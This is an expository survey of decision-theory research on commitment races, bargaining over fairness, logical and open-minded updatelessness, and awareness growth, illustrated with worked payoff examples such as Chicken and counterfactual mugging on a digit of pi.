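Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT, replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that seems committed. Suppose two players are splitting $10, and one of them demands $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the player demanding $6 would get slightly less than $5 on average. A fair demand would have earned the full $5. Committing earlier doesn't help that player, because the probability of acceptance depends only on the size of the demand.

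When a demand d exceeds the share f that the responder thinks fair, the responder accepts with a probability just below f/d. If B demands 6.67 units and A thinks 5 would be fair, A accepts with a probability just under 5/6.67, or 0.75. B can then expect just under 5 units, so it gains nothing by demanding more than A thinks fair. A can expect about 0.75 × 3.33 = 2.5 units, which is 0.83 less than it would get by giving in but 2.5 more than it would get by refusing outright.

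Yudkowsky's rule also requires half as much confidence that B will back down as refusing every unfair demand does. Let k be A's prior probability that B would lower its demand to 5 on learning how A responds. Refusing every unfair demand is worth 5k to A, and giving in is worth 3.33, so refusing is better only if k is above two thirds. Yudkowsky's rule is worth 5k + 2.5 × (1 − k), which is better than giving in when k is above one third.

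Yudkowsky had put forward a related idea in an earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. There an agent accepts a bargain that it considers unfair only if the other side also ends up with less than in the fair one. In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each party should simply get what the other thinks it deserves. Here are the results for the ten units, treating "just under" as equal:

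| How the matter ends | A expects | B expects | Units wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0 |
| Both insist | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B demands 6.67, A accepts 75% of the time | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| A demands 5, B accepts two thirds of the time | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Each gets what the other thinks fair (Armstrong) | 3.33 | 5 | 1.67 |

Armstrong's proposal wastes less than the probabilistic rule. Another commenter objected that under it, neither side's own payoff depends on what it grants the other. A could threaten to declare that B deserves only 2, because A would lose nothing by doing so. Under Yudkowsky's rule, a side that asks for more than the other thinks fair does worse as a result.

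### Whose idea of fairness?

To use the rule, an agent needs a value for f. In a game with $10 and two identical players, $5 is the obvious choice, but A and B disagree about f. Yudkowsky's earlier post assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and covers only how to act on it. *Cooperative Oracles*, which develops the idea formally, gives each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Evolution toward demanding half, as in Ellingsen's model, wouldn't settle their disagreement either, because here half of the units and an equal fraction of each side's maximum are different splits.

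If B also follows Yudkowsky's rule but thinks a fair split gives A 3.33, it accepts A's demand for 5 only two thirds of the time. The two then fail to agree a third of the time when A makes the demand and a quarter of the time when B does. This is much better than certain war. The rule also calls for fewer refusals when failure is worse for both sides. If each side lost a further 10 units when a deal failed, A would have to refuse B's demand for 6.67 only slightly more than one time in ten.

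A proposer who cares only about the result would avoid even that waste by asking for exactly what the responder thinks fair, which the responder would accept. An agent therefore benefits from being known for a fairness standard that favors itself. If B sincerely announces that A deserves only 1 unit, an A that cares only about the result would ask for 1. So the rule resists greedy demands, but it doesn't stop an agent from committing to a greedy standard of fairness.

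A commenter pressed this point against Yudkowsky. The other player could punish the responder for using a different standard from its own, until the responder would do better by switching. In the example, A would already do better by switching. If B keeps its standard, A gets 2.5 by its own standard and 3.33 by adopting B's. The players would then be racing to commit to a standard first.

Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would bargain in a way that gives nobody a reason to try to outsmart the other, and would refuse offers from an opponent who tried anyway. The commenter replied that this is itself a higher-level view about fair play, and asked why most advanced AIs should share it. For example, a young AI would want to be stubborn if its early prior led it to believe that others were predicting it and would give way.

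DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. The history of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) supports that criticism. The piece originally argued that an AI could protect itself simply by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and kept a smaller claim, that if both sides race and their commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution can keep the overlap from growing into a disaster. The 1.67 units between A and B would be an overlap of that kind.

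### Whether a decision theory can solve it

Dai, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. Yudkowsky had described what to do in one game, and Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even one as informal as UDT1.1. Others who had tried seemed stuck at the same point. Dai thought it just as plausible that everyone would keep racing to make the best commitments they could as fast as they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution would need.

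Kokotajlo later became more hopeful about outcomes than about theory. On this view, there may be no simple algorithm like CDT, EDT or UDT that does well among many different agents who learn about each other and make commitments. The messy judgment of ordinary people may do better. Kokotajlo therefore suggests looking at other designs, such as an AI that rejects any plan it recognizes as letting others exploit it, or one that postpones thinking about hostile opponents until it understands bargaining better.

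Kokotajlo also points out that the incentive to bully depends on the other agents. Early, greedy commitments work against agents who respond only to consequences, but they waste resources and start fights when the other agents have learned or inherited defenses. Few agents will respond only to consequences unless someone designs them that way, and Kokotajlo expects rational AIs to handle the problem better than humans, who handle it fairly well. A critic replied that the defenses can clash too, since one agent may commit to being nasty for the same reason that another commits to resisting.

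Kokotajlo still ranks the problem among the most important to work on, and has become warier of commitments in general. After first learning about updatelessness, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that the resolution was not really binding. Kokotajlo had no clear example of the harm it would have done, but suspected that every available version of updatelessness would have led to some disastrous behavior.

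Dai doubted that human bargaining is a reassuring standard. Many people give in to empty threats, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. AIs that learn to bargain from humans, or defer to them, might do no better, and future threats may look nothing like those that human instincts evolved to handle. Kokotajlo agreed that AIs deferring to humans would bargain about as well as those humans. If AI does lead to a really nasty conflict, Kokotajlo would put much of the probability on this route, and perhaps even more on people building AIs that respond only to consequences.

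## An agent with a reason not to learn a mathematical fact

An agent that chooses based on its prior can have a reason not to work out a mathematical fact, even when the answer would be useful to it. The reason is similar to the one an AI can have for avoiding evidence about a rival by declining to simulate it.

### Counterfactual mugging on a digit of pi

Another version of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been even. The predictor can let the agent choose which digit to use before explaining the game, to show that it hasn't picked a convenient one.

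The digit is fixed, and a long enough calculation would reveal it. But an agent that hasn't done the calculation still needs a probability, and the sensible one is one half. Under that prior, a policy of paying is worth $450, the same as with the coin.

Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of one. Researchers therefore model this ignorance with a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a stock market in which each statement is a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the price of the share is the statement's probability. A growing number of simple programs trade on these prices, and the inductor sets the prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If no fast program can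 predict a distant digit of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10%.

A logically updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it held before doing some calculation, and still follows that policy afterward. *Universal Inductors*, written just after the paper that introduced logical induction, names a logically updateless version of UDT as the goal.

Suppose instead that the agent computes the digit first and then decides whether to pay based on the result. If the digit is even, paying loses $100, so the agent refuses. If the digit is odd, the predictor concludes that the agent would have refused had it been even, and pays nothing. By the agent's beliefs before the computation, computing first costs it an expected $450.

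Knowing the digit can also be worth money. Soto, whose argument comes next, imagines a quiz host who asks for its parity. If the prize is $300, an agent that guesses can expect $150 and an agent that has done the calculation gets the full $300. An agent that faces one mugging and one quiz can then expect:

| What the agent does | Mugging | Quiz | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides to pay and never computes the digit | $450 | $150 | $600 |
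| Computes the digit first and acts on it everywhere | $0 | $300 | $300 |
| Plans to pay in the mugging and to compute in the quiz | $450 | $300 | $750 |

Of the options in the first two rows, ignorance is better unless the agent expects more than three quizzes for every mugging. The option in the last row is better than both, but the agent must know in advance which offers and questions are coming.

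### The same choice for every fact

Martín Soto, who has tried to formalize logical updatelessness, argued in 2024 that agents usually don't know this, so they face a trade-off over every piece of information. The trade-off applies to the hundredth digit of pi, to the tenth, and to whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Learning a fact helps an agent in every situation where the fact matters, including many it can't foresee. But if its later choices depend on the fact, it can no longer cooperate with the version of itself that would exist if the fact had turned out differently. In the mugging, that cooperation is worth $450.

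Soto cares about the unlikely case of a predictor interested in pi because bargaining has the same structure. When Alice played Chicken, the evidence that could hurt her was seeing the other driver dare. But she can also learn about the other driver by simulating it, making a rough guess about it, or thinking through the incentives of the game, all of which are calculations. Acting on the results can hurt her just as reacting to a dare did, so she might prefer to commit before calculating.

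The pi version shows why an agent can't learn everything first and decide afterwards which facts to use. Suppose it computes the digit and then decides whether to ignore it. If the digit is even, ignoring it costs $100 and brings in nothing, so the agent uses it and refuses to pay. If the digit is odd, the agent would be willing to ignore it, but the predictor's decision depends only on what the agent would do if the digit were even. To collect the $450, the agent therefore has to ignore the digit whatever it is, and it could adopt that rule without computing the digit.

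A commenter suggested designing software that can handle any dangerous fact safely. Soto thought the proposals were all versions of a mental sandbox, in which an agent does its risky thinking in isolation. In Soto's view, they all fail because something still has to decide what leaves the sandbox.

### How long to think before choosing

Abram Demski, a longtime UDT researcher, describes a UDT agent as one that wants to move first in every game, or at least to have the option, and to know how everyone else will respond to each policy it might pick. When two such agents meet, each tries to work out the other's behavior as a function of its own. But this is a kind of learning, and each wants to choose before it learns, which leads to what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

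The two UDT agents are like people who have to write down their decisions at the same moment without seeing each other's. Other agents face simultaneous choices too, but they can draw on experience of similar games. UDT agents also have to choose a whole policy, so they have more options to consider and less time to consider them.

An agent must do some reasoning before it chooses, so it needs a point at which to stop. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed running a logical inductor for a short time and choosing a policy by the beliefs it has reached. The policy is a program that can take the inductor's later beliefs as input and specifies how to use them. In the mugging, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to compute in the short run.

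The method also handles a puzzle in which the agent has more computing time than the predictor. The predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it is at least 95% confident that the agent will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The agent could use its extra time to work out whether the closed box is full. If it does so before choosing, it has no reason to leave the $1,000. The predictor expects this and leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead fixes its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce its reasoning, it can commit to leaving the $1,000 behind and collect the million.

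The agent's choices then depend on the length of the first run. A shorter run lets the agent pay in muggings that depend on easier calculations, but it also makes the agent choose its policy using cruder beliefs. Logical induction guarantees good beliefs in the long run but almost nothing about early ones, so the prior that fixes the policy is likely to be immature.

The negotiation over $100 from the start of this report can show what this costs in dollars. In that negotiation, the agent overrated its demand for $80, which was worth $26 less than asking for half. Suppose a second hour of thought would correct that mistake and also reveal the digit of pi. An agent that stops after one hour gains $450 in each mugging and loses $26 in each negotiation, so stopping early leaves it better off only if it meets at most 17 such negotiations per mugging. The agent can't tell this after one hour,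 because it still believes that demanding $80 is the better choice.

Demski offers no principle for choosing the stopping point and calls the approach a dirty trick, though one that solves more problems at once than any other known trick. A commenter proposed adding stages, so that a very early state of the inductor decides how to use a slightly later one, which decides how to use the next. Soto replied that more stages give more protection against harmful knowledge but leave more of the decision to a very early and ignorant selector. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because an agent can know exactly which facts to ignore only if it has already learned them by thinking about them at length, or if it started with a lucky prior. Some stopping points may still work well for the situations people and AIs meet.

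### Updating on some things and not on others

A partially updateless agent updates on some kinds of information and not on others. The two extremes are updating on everything and full updatelessness, which according to Soto is the only way for an agent to make sure that it never wishes it had bound itself earlier. The theories in between don't form a single scale. For example, an agent that updates on digits of pi but not on its rivals' moves is neither more nor less updateless than one that does the reverse. With three kinds of information, there are eight possible combinations, including the two extremes.

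One commenter suggested the natural rule of updating on calculations but being updateless about observations. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking. It pays in the ordinary counterfactual mugging and refuses in the version with pi, a loss the commenter was willing to accept because such offers should be rare. Demski has also suggested that it may be wiser to be updateless only about observations.

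Soto doubts that the line between mathematical and empirical facts is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine's criticism of the distinction between truths that depend only on meaning and truths that depend on experience. Another commenter answered that unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about mathematics but not about the world. That test seems enough to sort most cases.

Soto's other worry, that some agents may not respect the line, is harder to answer. If Alice updates on calculations, an opponent can beat her by daring in a way she can deduce, for instance by publishing a program that always dares. She works out what the program does, swerves and gets −1, although she would not have swerved if she had merely seen the other car coming. Soto would be content to update on calculations if every other agent did the same, but thinks some may commit early, before their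 beliefs have converged.

No rule that ignores an agent's beliefs can determine how updateless she should be. In the quiz example, the right choice depends on whether she expects more than three quizzes per mugging, and in Chicken it depends on how many opponents would exploit her. Two agents with different priors will therefore choose different degrees of updatelessness, and they can clash over this just as A and B clashed over fairness. Soto thinks that open-minded updatelessness, a proposal for agents whose awareness grows, does not remove this trade-off.

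Soto thinks an agent can look for topics that are usually safe to learn about. It might notice that insights of a certain kind rarely weaken anyone's bargaining power, and then study that area freely. Humans have learned a great deal, apparently without losing much bargaining power. If developers saw a young AI about to make a crude commitment out of fear of being too late, they could teach it things they were already confident were harmless. Soto's example is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off.

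Soto is less confident that superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person, would work this out by themselves. Soto denies that most of them are very likely (more than 80%) to converge on the same well-defined degree of updatelessness, that this degree is very likely to be high, and that they are very likely to reach efficient deals easily without commitment races. Soto's own estimate for these claims is below 50%. The figures are personal judgments about agents that nobody has yet observed, but Soto gives an argument for them. Greater intelligence makes it easier to do a fixed task, such as beating a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of yourself. Bargaining is partly like playing against a copy, because smarter agents find better ways of cooperating and also better ways of taking a little more than their share.

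Soto also asks which agents would survive. An updateless agent bets heavily on its prior, somewhat like a gambler who stakes everything every round on a coin that wins 60% of the time. At even odds this gives the highest expected wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. Agents that update avoid the worst outcomes and may last longer, unless others exploit them so often that they run out of resources too. Soto leaves open which effect is stronger.

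### Does an updateless agent ever need to stay ignorant?

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent doesn't refuse to learn things. It reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted, so no fact can disrupt its cooperation with its other possible selves. The only exception would be if another agent punished it for knowing something, and that agent should lose something of its own by doing so.

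The last row of the table shows that Yudkowsky is right when an agent has a complete plan. That agent computes the digit whenever doing so is useful, and still pays the predictor. Soto agreed, and said that describing agents as afraid to learn was a simplification. He restated the trade-off as whether to let an action depend on a fact, which the agent has to decide before it knows which dependence will help.

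The objection is stronger than Soto's reply allows, because an agent with little computing power doesn't have to list every possible offer. It could adopt a general clause, such as "in any bet on a calculation, respond as I would have wanted to before doing the calculation." It could then compute as many digits as it liked and still collect the $450 from a mugging it had never imagined, because it can easily reconstruct what it used to believe about an unknown digit. It therefore has no reason to avoid learning mathematics as such.

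The same clause does much worse in the negotiation, where the agent's earlier self was far too sure that counterparts would give in. Even after further thought corrects this belief, the clause requires the agent to respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so it may press the demand anyway. For an agent with limited computing power, the danger was always that it would act on bad beliefs. Yudkowsky's answer removes the need to avoid facts but leaves that danger in place.

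An agent's past self may also have had no opinion about which policy is best. To form one, the agent has to estimate what each policy would bring, using long calculations whose results it didn't know in advance. It could try to plan a response to every possible result, but that larger plan would need still more calculations. At some point the agent simply reacts to what it has worked out.

### Policies that a limited agent could compute and learn

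That last point comes from *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts in which a researcher who writes as Diffractor looks for a version of UDT that a computer could run. The series starts with how far the ideal theory is from being practical to compute. If an agent picks one of two actions at every step and then sees one of two things, it can find itself in 31 situations over five steps, which gives it about two billion policies. Over ten steps there are 1,023 situations and about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies.

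Faster computers wouldn't be enough, because the agent also has to learn what kind of environment it is in. For any policy, some possible environment rewards that policy and punishes every departure from it, so no method of learning does well in all environments. *UDT1.01* attributes a decade of slow progress on UDT to this problem. The theory seemed to need no learning only because its problem descriptions put all the necessary knowledge in the prior. An agent with an immature prior starts without that knowledge.

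Diffractor therefore considers only environments in which how an action in one situation changes the probabilities of what happens in another doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Describing such an environment with ten steps takes about four million numbers. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* reduces this to roughly two thousand by having the agent track only how its actions affect its expected utility, not which situations they affect. The count still roughly doubles with each additional step.

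The restriction also limits how much the agent's early plans can constrain it later. Suppose somebody's prediction of the agent's later behavior affects the chance of some early event. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, and in this class the influences of later situations add up, so their total is at most 1. If 1,000 later situations all matter to the event, each can shift its chance by only a tenth of a percentage point on average. In most of them, the agent will then do better to respond to its current situation than to honor the early plan, so it can recover from a bad start. But the limit holds only on average over the futures that the agent's prior expects. If events take a course that the prior considered very improbable, the agent might defer to its early self forever, and this is most likely to happen to an agent with a badly calibrated prior.

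UDT1.01 also specifies which past self to obey. The agent uses its current beliefs for ordinary effects on the future, but for effects on a branch that it didn't end up in, such as the $1,000 for an odd digit, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it would end up in. Here the agent pays the predictor because its self from just before the calculation would have wanted it to. This improves on obeying the earliest self because the agent can still use everything else it had learned by then. The agent can also break a promise when keeping it turns out to matter far less than something its past self didn't foresee.

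The agent can't defer to the self that would have existed if the digit of pi had been different, because there may be no fact about what that self would believe. If a coin had landed the other way, the rest of the world could have been much the same, but nobody can say what mathematics would look like if pi had a different digit.

*Essential Miscellanea* also gives conditions under which an agent should prefer to delay a decision. A logical inductor comes to expect that thinking longer will lead to a better choice, provided that taking an action now is worth no more than the value the agent expects to assign that action later. This assumption fails in the situations that lead to commitment races, where an opponent can see a commitment made today but isn't clever enough to predict what the agent will decide tomorrow. Against such a driver, Alice gets 0 by committing at once and −1 by waiting.

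The project is unfinished. Diffractor announced ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the series lists only five. The proof that the algorithm is optimal relies on assumptions that Diffractor considers worryingly strong, and Diffractor couldn't get it to work with a logical inductor. One obstacle is that the number of statements an inductor explicitly holds beliefs about grows only moderately with time, while *UDT1.01* notes that the number of questions of the form "what happens to my expected utility if I do this in that situation?" grows exponentially.

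More recent work examines whether updateless agents would stay updateless. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time, for example when they build successors or change their own code. Earlier research studied agents that had to prove that their actions would meet a goal, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a proof system can establish its own reliability. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximize expected utility, and sketch basic positive results for several versions of UDT. Such stability would be desirable if the agent started from a good prior, but it would also preserve the mistakes of an immature one.

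## An agent that discovers a possibility its plan left out

An agent that hasn't computed a digit of pi still knows that the digit is either even or odd. Alice, the driver who plays Chicken against a predictor, may not know all the possibilities. So far she has known that some predictors are crazy, meaning that they dare whatever her policy is, and has only had to estimate how common they are. Suppose instead that the idea has never occurred to her. She believes that every predictor foresees her policy and responds sensibly to it. She therefore commits to always daring and expects a payoff of 0 for certain, but the predictor dares too.

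### Why she can't simply update

Updating can only rescale the probabilities of possibilities an agent already has in mind. Alice had considered only a normal predictor, which swerves for a driver who always dares. The predictor's dare rules out that possibility, so she has no others whose probabilities she can rescale.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, split ordinary learning into two parts. The agent becomes certain of what it has learned, and its probabilities conditional on that fact stay the same. Both parts assume a fixed set of possibilities. Awareness growth is the change in that set when an agent conceives of something new.

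Their example is someone who wonders whether tonight's film will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Realizing that the dialogue might be easy or difficult splits each old possibility in two, which is called refinement. Realizing that the film might be a drama adds a possibility that fits none of the old ones, which is called expansion. Alice's discovery is an expansion. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) proposes a model in which a discovery can leave an agent less certain, because it has a new idea to interpret, or more certain, because it has learned something about its own ignorance.

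Alice could have prepared for surprises by giving some probability to a catch-all, such as "the predictor is of some kind I haven't thought of". Philosophers have widely regarded catch-alls as defective, and have concluded that the standard theory of updating can't cover awareness growth. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* rejects that argument and describes awareness growth as becoming able to tell apart possibilities one had previously lumped together.

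A catch-all would make Alice more cautious. If she assumed that any unknown kind of predictor would dare regardless, giving the catch-all 15% would make always daring worth −1.5, so she would yield and get −1 instead. But the catch-all wouldn't settle what she should do if she later discovered a specific possibility. She might give it 5%, commit to always daring, then think of crazy predictors and decide that she should have given them 40%. She would still have to choose between her old plan and a new one.

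### Keeping the plan or choosing again

Macé and colleagues call an agent closed-mindedly updateless if it ignores awareness growth and carries on with its plan. A closed-minded Alice thinks of crazy predictors, realizes she is facing one, dares anyway and loses 10. She is consistent over time, but only by relying on a prior she now knows was incomplete. Closed-mindedness can also leave an agent with no instructions, for example if it discovers a rule that forbids the move it had planned. It could then reconsider, or follow the possible plan closest to the old one.

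An open-minded agent replaces its prior with the probabilities it should have assigned at time 0, the point from which it evaluates policies, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. In the ex ante optimal version of open-minded updatelessness (OMU), the agent then follows the policy that is best under this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

In a deliberately unrealistic example, Macé and colleagues have Alice assign equal probability to every type of predictor she can think of. The crazy type then gets p = 1/2, so always daring is worth −5 and yielding −1, and she swerves. A more careful Alice might ask how bargainers come to have their dispositions and conclude that p should have been 0.05. Always daring is then worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes, as she would have if she had known about crazy predictors from the start.

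The open-minded Alice is therefore still updateless. She uses the dare only to think of a new possibility, and sets p as though she hadn't seen the dare. An updateful Alice would treat the dare as evidence about the predictor and swerve whatever p was.

The dare might instead have made her suspect that the predictor swerved and that her eyes had deceived her, in which case daring would be safe. Macé and colleagues mention this possibility but simply assume that she thinks of the crazy type.

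### A dare meant to change her mind

A normal predictor can foresee all of this. Alice's full policy specifies what she does if she sees a swerve, if she sees a dare and thinks of nothing new, and if she sees a dare and thinks of crazy predictors. If she would dare in every case, a normal predictor swerves, and she never thinks of crazy predictors. If she would swerve after thinking of them, a normal predictor dares, knowing that the dare will give her the idea. She then gets −1 from a predictor that would have swerved for a closed-minded driver.

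Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable when an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than it would have with its earlier policy. They also define an unexploitable version of OMU, in which the agent adopts the revised policy unless doing so would make it exploitable. In that case, the agent accepts only policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew. In Chicken, with p above 1/10, that means always daring, which is worth −10p.

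In this game, the unexploitable version and closed-mindedness lead to the same action, but in other cases they can differ. If Alice had planned her drive home without considering that a road might be flooded, no adversary would benefit from her thinking of it, so the unexploitable version would let her change her route.

The next table shows how Alice responds to a dare after she has thought of crazy predictors, and the value of her policy under the revised prior.

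| How Alice decides | Revised p = 0.05 | Revised p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Swerves, −1 | Swerves, −1 |
| Closed-minded | Dares, −0.5 | Dares, −5 |
| Open-minded, ex ante optimal | Dares, −0.5 | Swerves, −1 |
| Open-minded, unexploitable | Dares, −0.5 | Dares, −5 |

Alice can't always be both ex ante optimal and unexploitable, because she can't tell which type of predictor is daring her and so must respond to both in the same way. If she swerves instead of always daring, she gains 9 against a crazy predictor and loses 1 against a normal one. Under the revised prior, her expected gain is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, where p is the probability that the predictor is crazy. At p = 0.5 she gains 4 on average, although she loses 1 to every normal predictor. The same conflict arises whenever an adversary can make an agent change its mind in a way that benefits the adversary, and changing its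 mind hurts the agent in those cases but is still the best policy on average.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version and think the other gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice had known of both types from the start, with the same p, she would have chosen to yield, and normal predictors would have dared. Thinking of the crazy type late leaves her no worse off than if she had known about it all along.

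Kokotajlo asked why this should be less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which someone learns that you give in to threats and so threatens you. Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the proposal, asked in return whether Kokotajlo thought agents should never swerve, however likely they think it is that the predictor is crazy. An agent with any threshold for swerving will sometimes swerve for a normal predictor. OMU lets Alice apply her threshold to a type she had overlooked.

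### Reasons to close one's mind

An agent that follows the ex ante optimal version might still want to become closed-minded later, but Macé and colleagues think this would require at least one of three conditions. Staying open-minded might take more computation. The agent might expect staying open-minded to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now. Or others might treat a closed-minded agent differently, for instance because its policy is easier for them to simulate and so a more effective commitment.

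The last condition can matter a lot in Chicken. Suppose Alice already knows about crazy predictors, that 4% of predictors are stubborn, and that the others misread a closed-minded driver 1% of the time. If she is closed-minded, always daring is worth about −0.5. Suppose the others misread an open-minded driver 8% of the time, because they also have to work out what might occur to her and how she would respond. If she is open-minded, always daring is worth about −1.17, so she would do better to yield and get −1. Closing her mind therefore gains her about 0.5.

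An Alice who has never thought of crazy predictors believes that every predictor is normal, and she may be more tempted to close her mind. If she suspects that a predictor could somehow talk her out of her plan, then by her own beliefs she gets 0 if she closes her mind and might get −1 if she stays open. She has a reason to stay open only if she expects her more aware self to judge better than she does now. OMU therefore depends on a kind of deference to a later self, and the agents who most need to defer are those whose current beliefs give them no particular reason to. Macé and colleagues note that a rigorous treatment would have to model an agent's beliefs about its own future beliefs, which their framework doesn't do.

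### How likely is a possibility she had never considered?

The outcome now depends on the revised p. Macé and colleagues take the method for setting priors as given, but the choice of method can decide the outcome. If Alice gives every type on her list the same probability, a newly discovered type gets more than 1/10 whenever the list has fewer than ten entries. An adversary could then make her yield by bringing a new kind of stubborn predictor to her attention, however far-fetched.

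The best-known rule for revising beliefs after discovering a new possibility is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. Under this rule, the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities should stay the same. Someone who thought a film was twice as likely to be German as French should still think so after realizing that it might be a drama.

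The rule doesn't fix the probability of the new possibility. Alice had only one hypothesis, so she has no ratio to preserve, and any p is compatible with the rule. With more hypotheses, the rule can preserve old mistakes. The agent that demands $80 out of $100 puts the chance of its counterpart giving in at 90% when it should be 30%. Suppose it now thinks of the bargaining program that rejects any offer below $30. If it gives this possibility 20% and keeps the old ratio of nine to one, it puts the chance of giving in at 72%. It then calculates the demand's expected value as $57.60 and prefers it to a certain $50, although the true expected value is $19.20. Under the rule, it would need to give the program more than about 31% before it asked for half.

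Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality, because becoming aware of a new possibility can be relevant to how likely the old ones are relative to each other. For example, an agent that thinks of negotiating software for the first time might suspect that its counterpart is a company, and that companies hold out more often than individuals do. Steele and Stefánsson therefore restrict the rule to discoveries that are irrelevant to this comparison.

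*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two examples against both forms of the rule. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of one half to the landlord and one half to Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Until now, you thought "a tenant is singing" exactly as likely as "Bob is singing". If you must keep that ratio, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. The sensible response is to move some probability equally from the landlord and Bob to the other tenant, perhaps leaving all three at one third.

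In the second example, you are about to see the toss of a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If you treat this like the shower example, you keep heads and the lion equally likely and take probability from both. You might end up with 40% for heads, 40% for the lion and 20% for Stonehenge, which the restricted rule allows but which is absurd for a fair coin. Heads should stay at one half, and the probability of Stonehenge should come only from the lion's. Since the two examples have the same formal structure but need opposite treatment, Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction will fix the rule.

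Mahtani suggests that people already have attitudes towards possibilities that aren't consciously available to them. Discovering another tenant in Bob's flat would astonish you if you had visited many times, but only mildly surprise you on a first visit. Alice could ask herself how surprised she would have been, before the game, to hear of a driver who dares regardless. Her answer would give her a starting point for p, but it would also tie p to the judgment of an earlier self who may have been naive. An open-minded prior is supposed to be the one that, by her present standards, she should have had.

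Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from Mahtani's examples. The agent should first work out how its set of possibilities has changed, and only then extend its probabilities to the new set. Alice would first decide whether a crazy predictor is a new kind of opponent or a variety of one she already had in mind, such as a normal predictor that makes mistakes.

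In a game, the other side may also choose what Alice becomes aware of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises this as a problem for reverse Bayesianism, since the resulting beliefs may not fit the opponent's reasons for broadening the player's awareness. The paper therefore applies the rule only to types that the newly aware player can't rule out. Alice can't copy this directly, because ruling out types after seeing a dare is updating on the dare. But her estimate for swerving already includes predictors that dare on purpose, because she gets −1 from them too. Manipulation is more dangerous if it affects p.

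### Meacham's initial credences

A philosophical proposal from 2010 arrives at nearly the same idea by another route. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, describes "cohesive decision theory", in which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do if it could have. A strategy s assigns an action to every decision the agent might face. Its value is

Σ ic(w : s) × u(w), summed over every way w that the world might be,

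where ic(w : s) is the agent's initial probability of w if it follows s, and u(w) is its utility. The agent takes the action that the best strategy recommends for its current situation.

Meacham considers three meanings of "initial", though he wasn't writing about awareness growth. If it refers to the probabilities the agent actually had first, Alice's p is zero and she keeps daring, like a closed-minded agent. Meacham finds this reading uncomfortable because it is arbitrary to favor the first beliefs an agent happened to hold. He is more attracted to "ur-priors", the probabilities an agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all. On this reading, Alice can be wrong about her own initial p, and she should correct it when she notices something she had missed, as an open-minded agent does. The third meaning is the initial probabilities of an ideal person in the agent's place.

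Meacham also considers an agent that doesn't know what its initial probabilities were. The agent averages over the candidates, weighted by how likely it now thinks each one is. Suppose Alice gives a 60% chance to p = 0.02 being the prior she ought to have had, and a 40% chance to p = 0.4. The average is 0.172, so always daring is worth −1.72 and she swerves. She can act without settling which prior was correct, but she still has to judge which candidates deserve weight. Philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct ur-prior for everybody. If there isn't, two drivers could both apply this method correctly and still collide.

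### Whether the trade-off remains

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that OMU doesn't remove the trade-off between learning and keeping a firm stance. OMU explores which partial commitments look beneficial given our current knowledge of game theory, and he considers that knowledge itself a prior.

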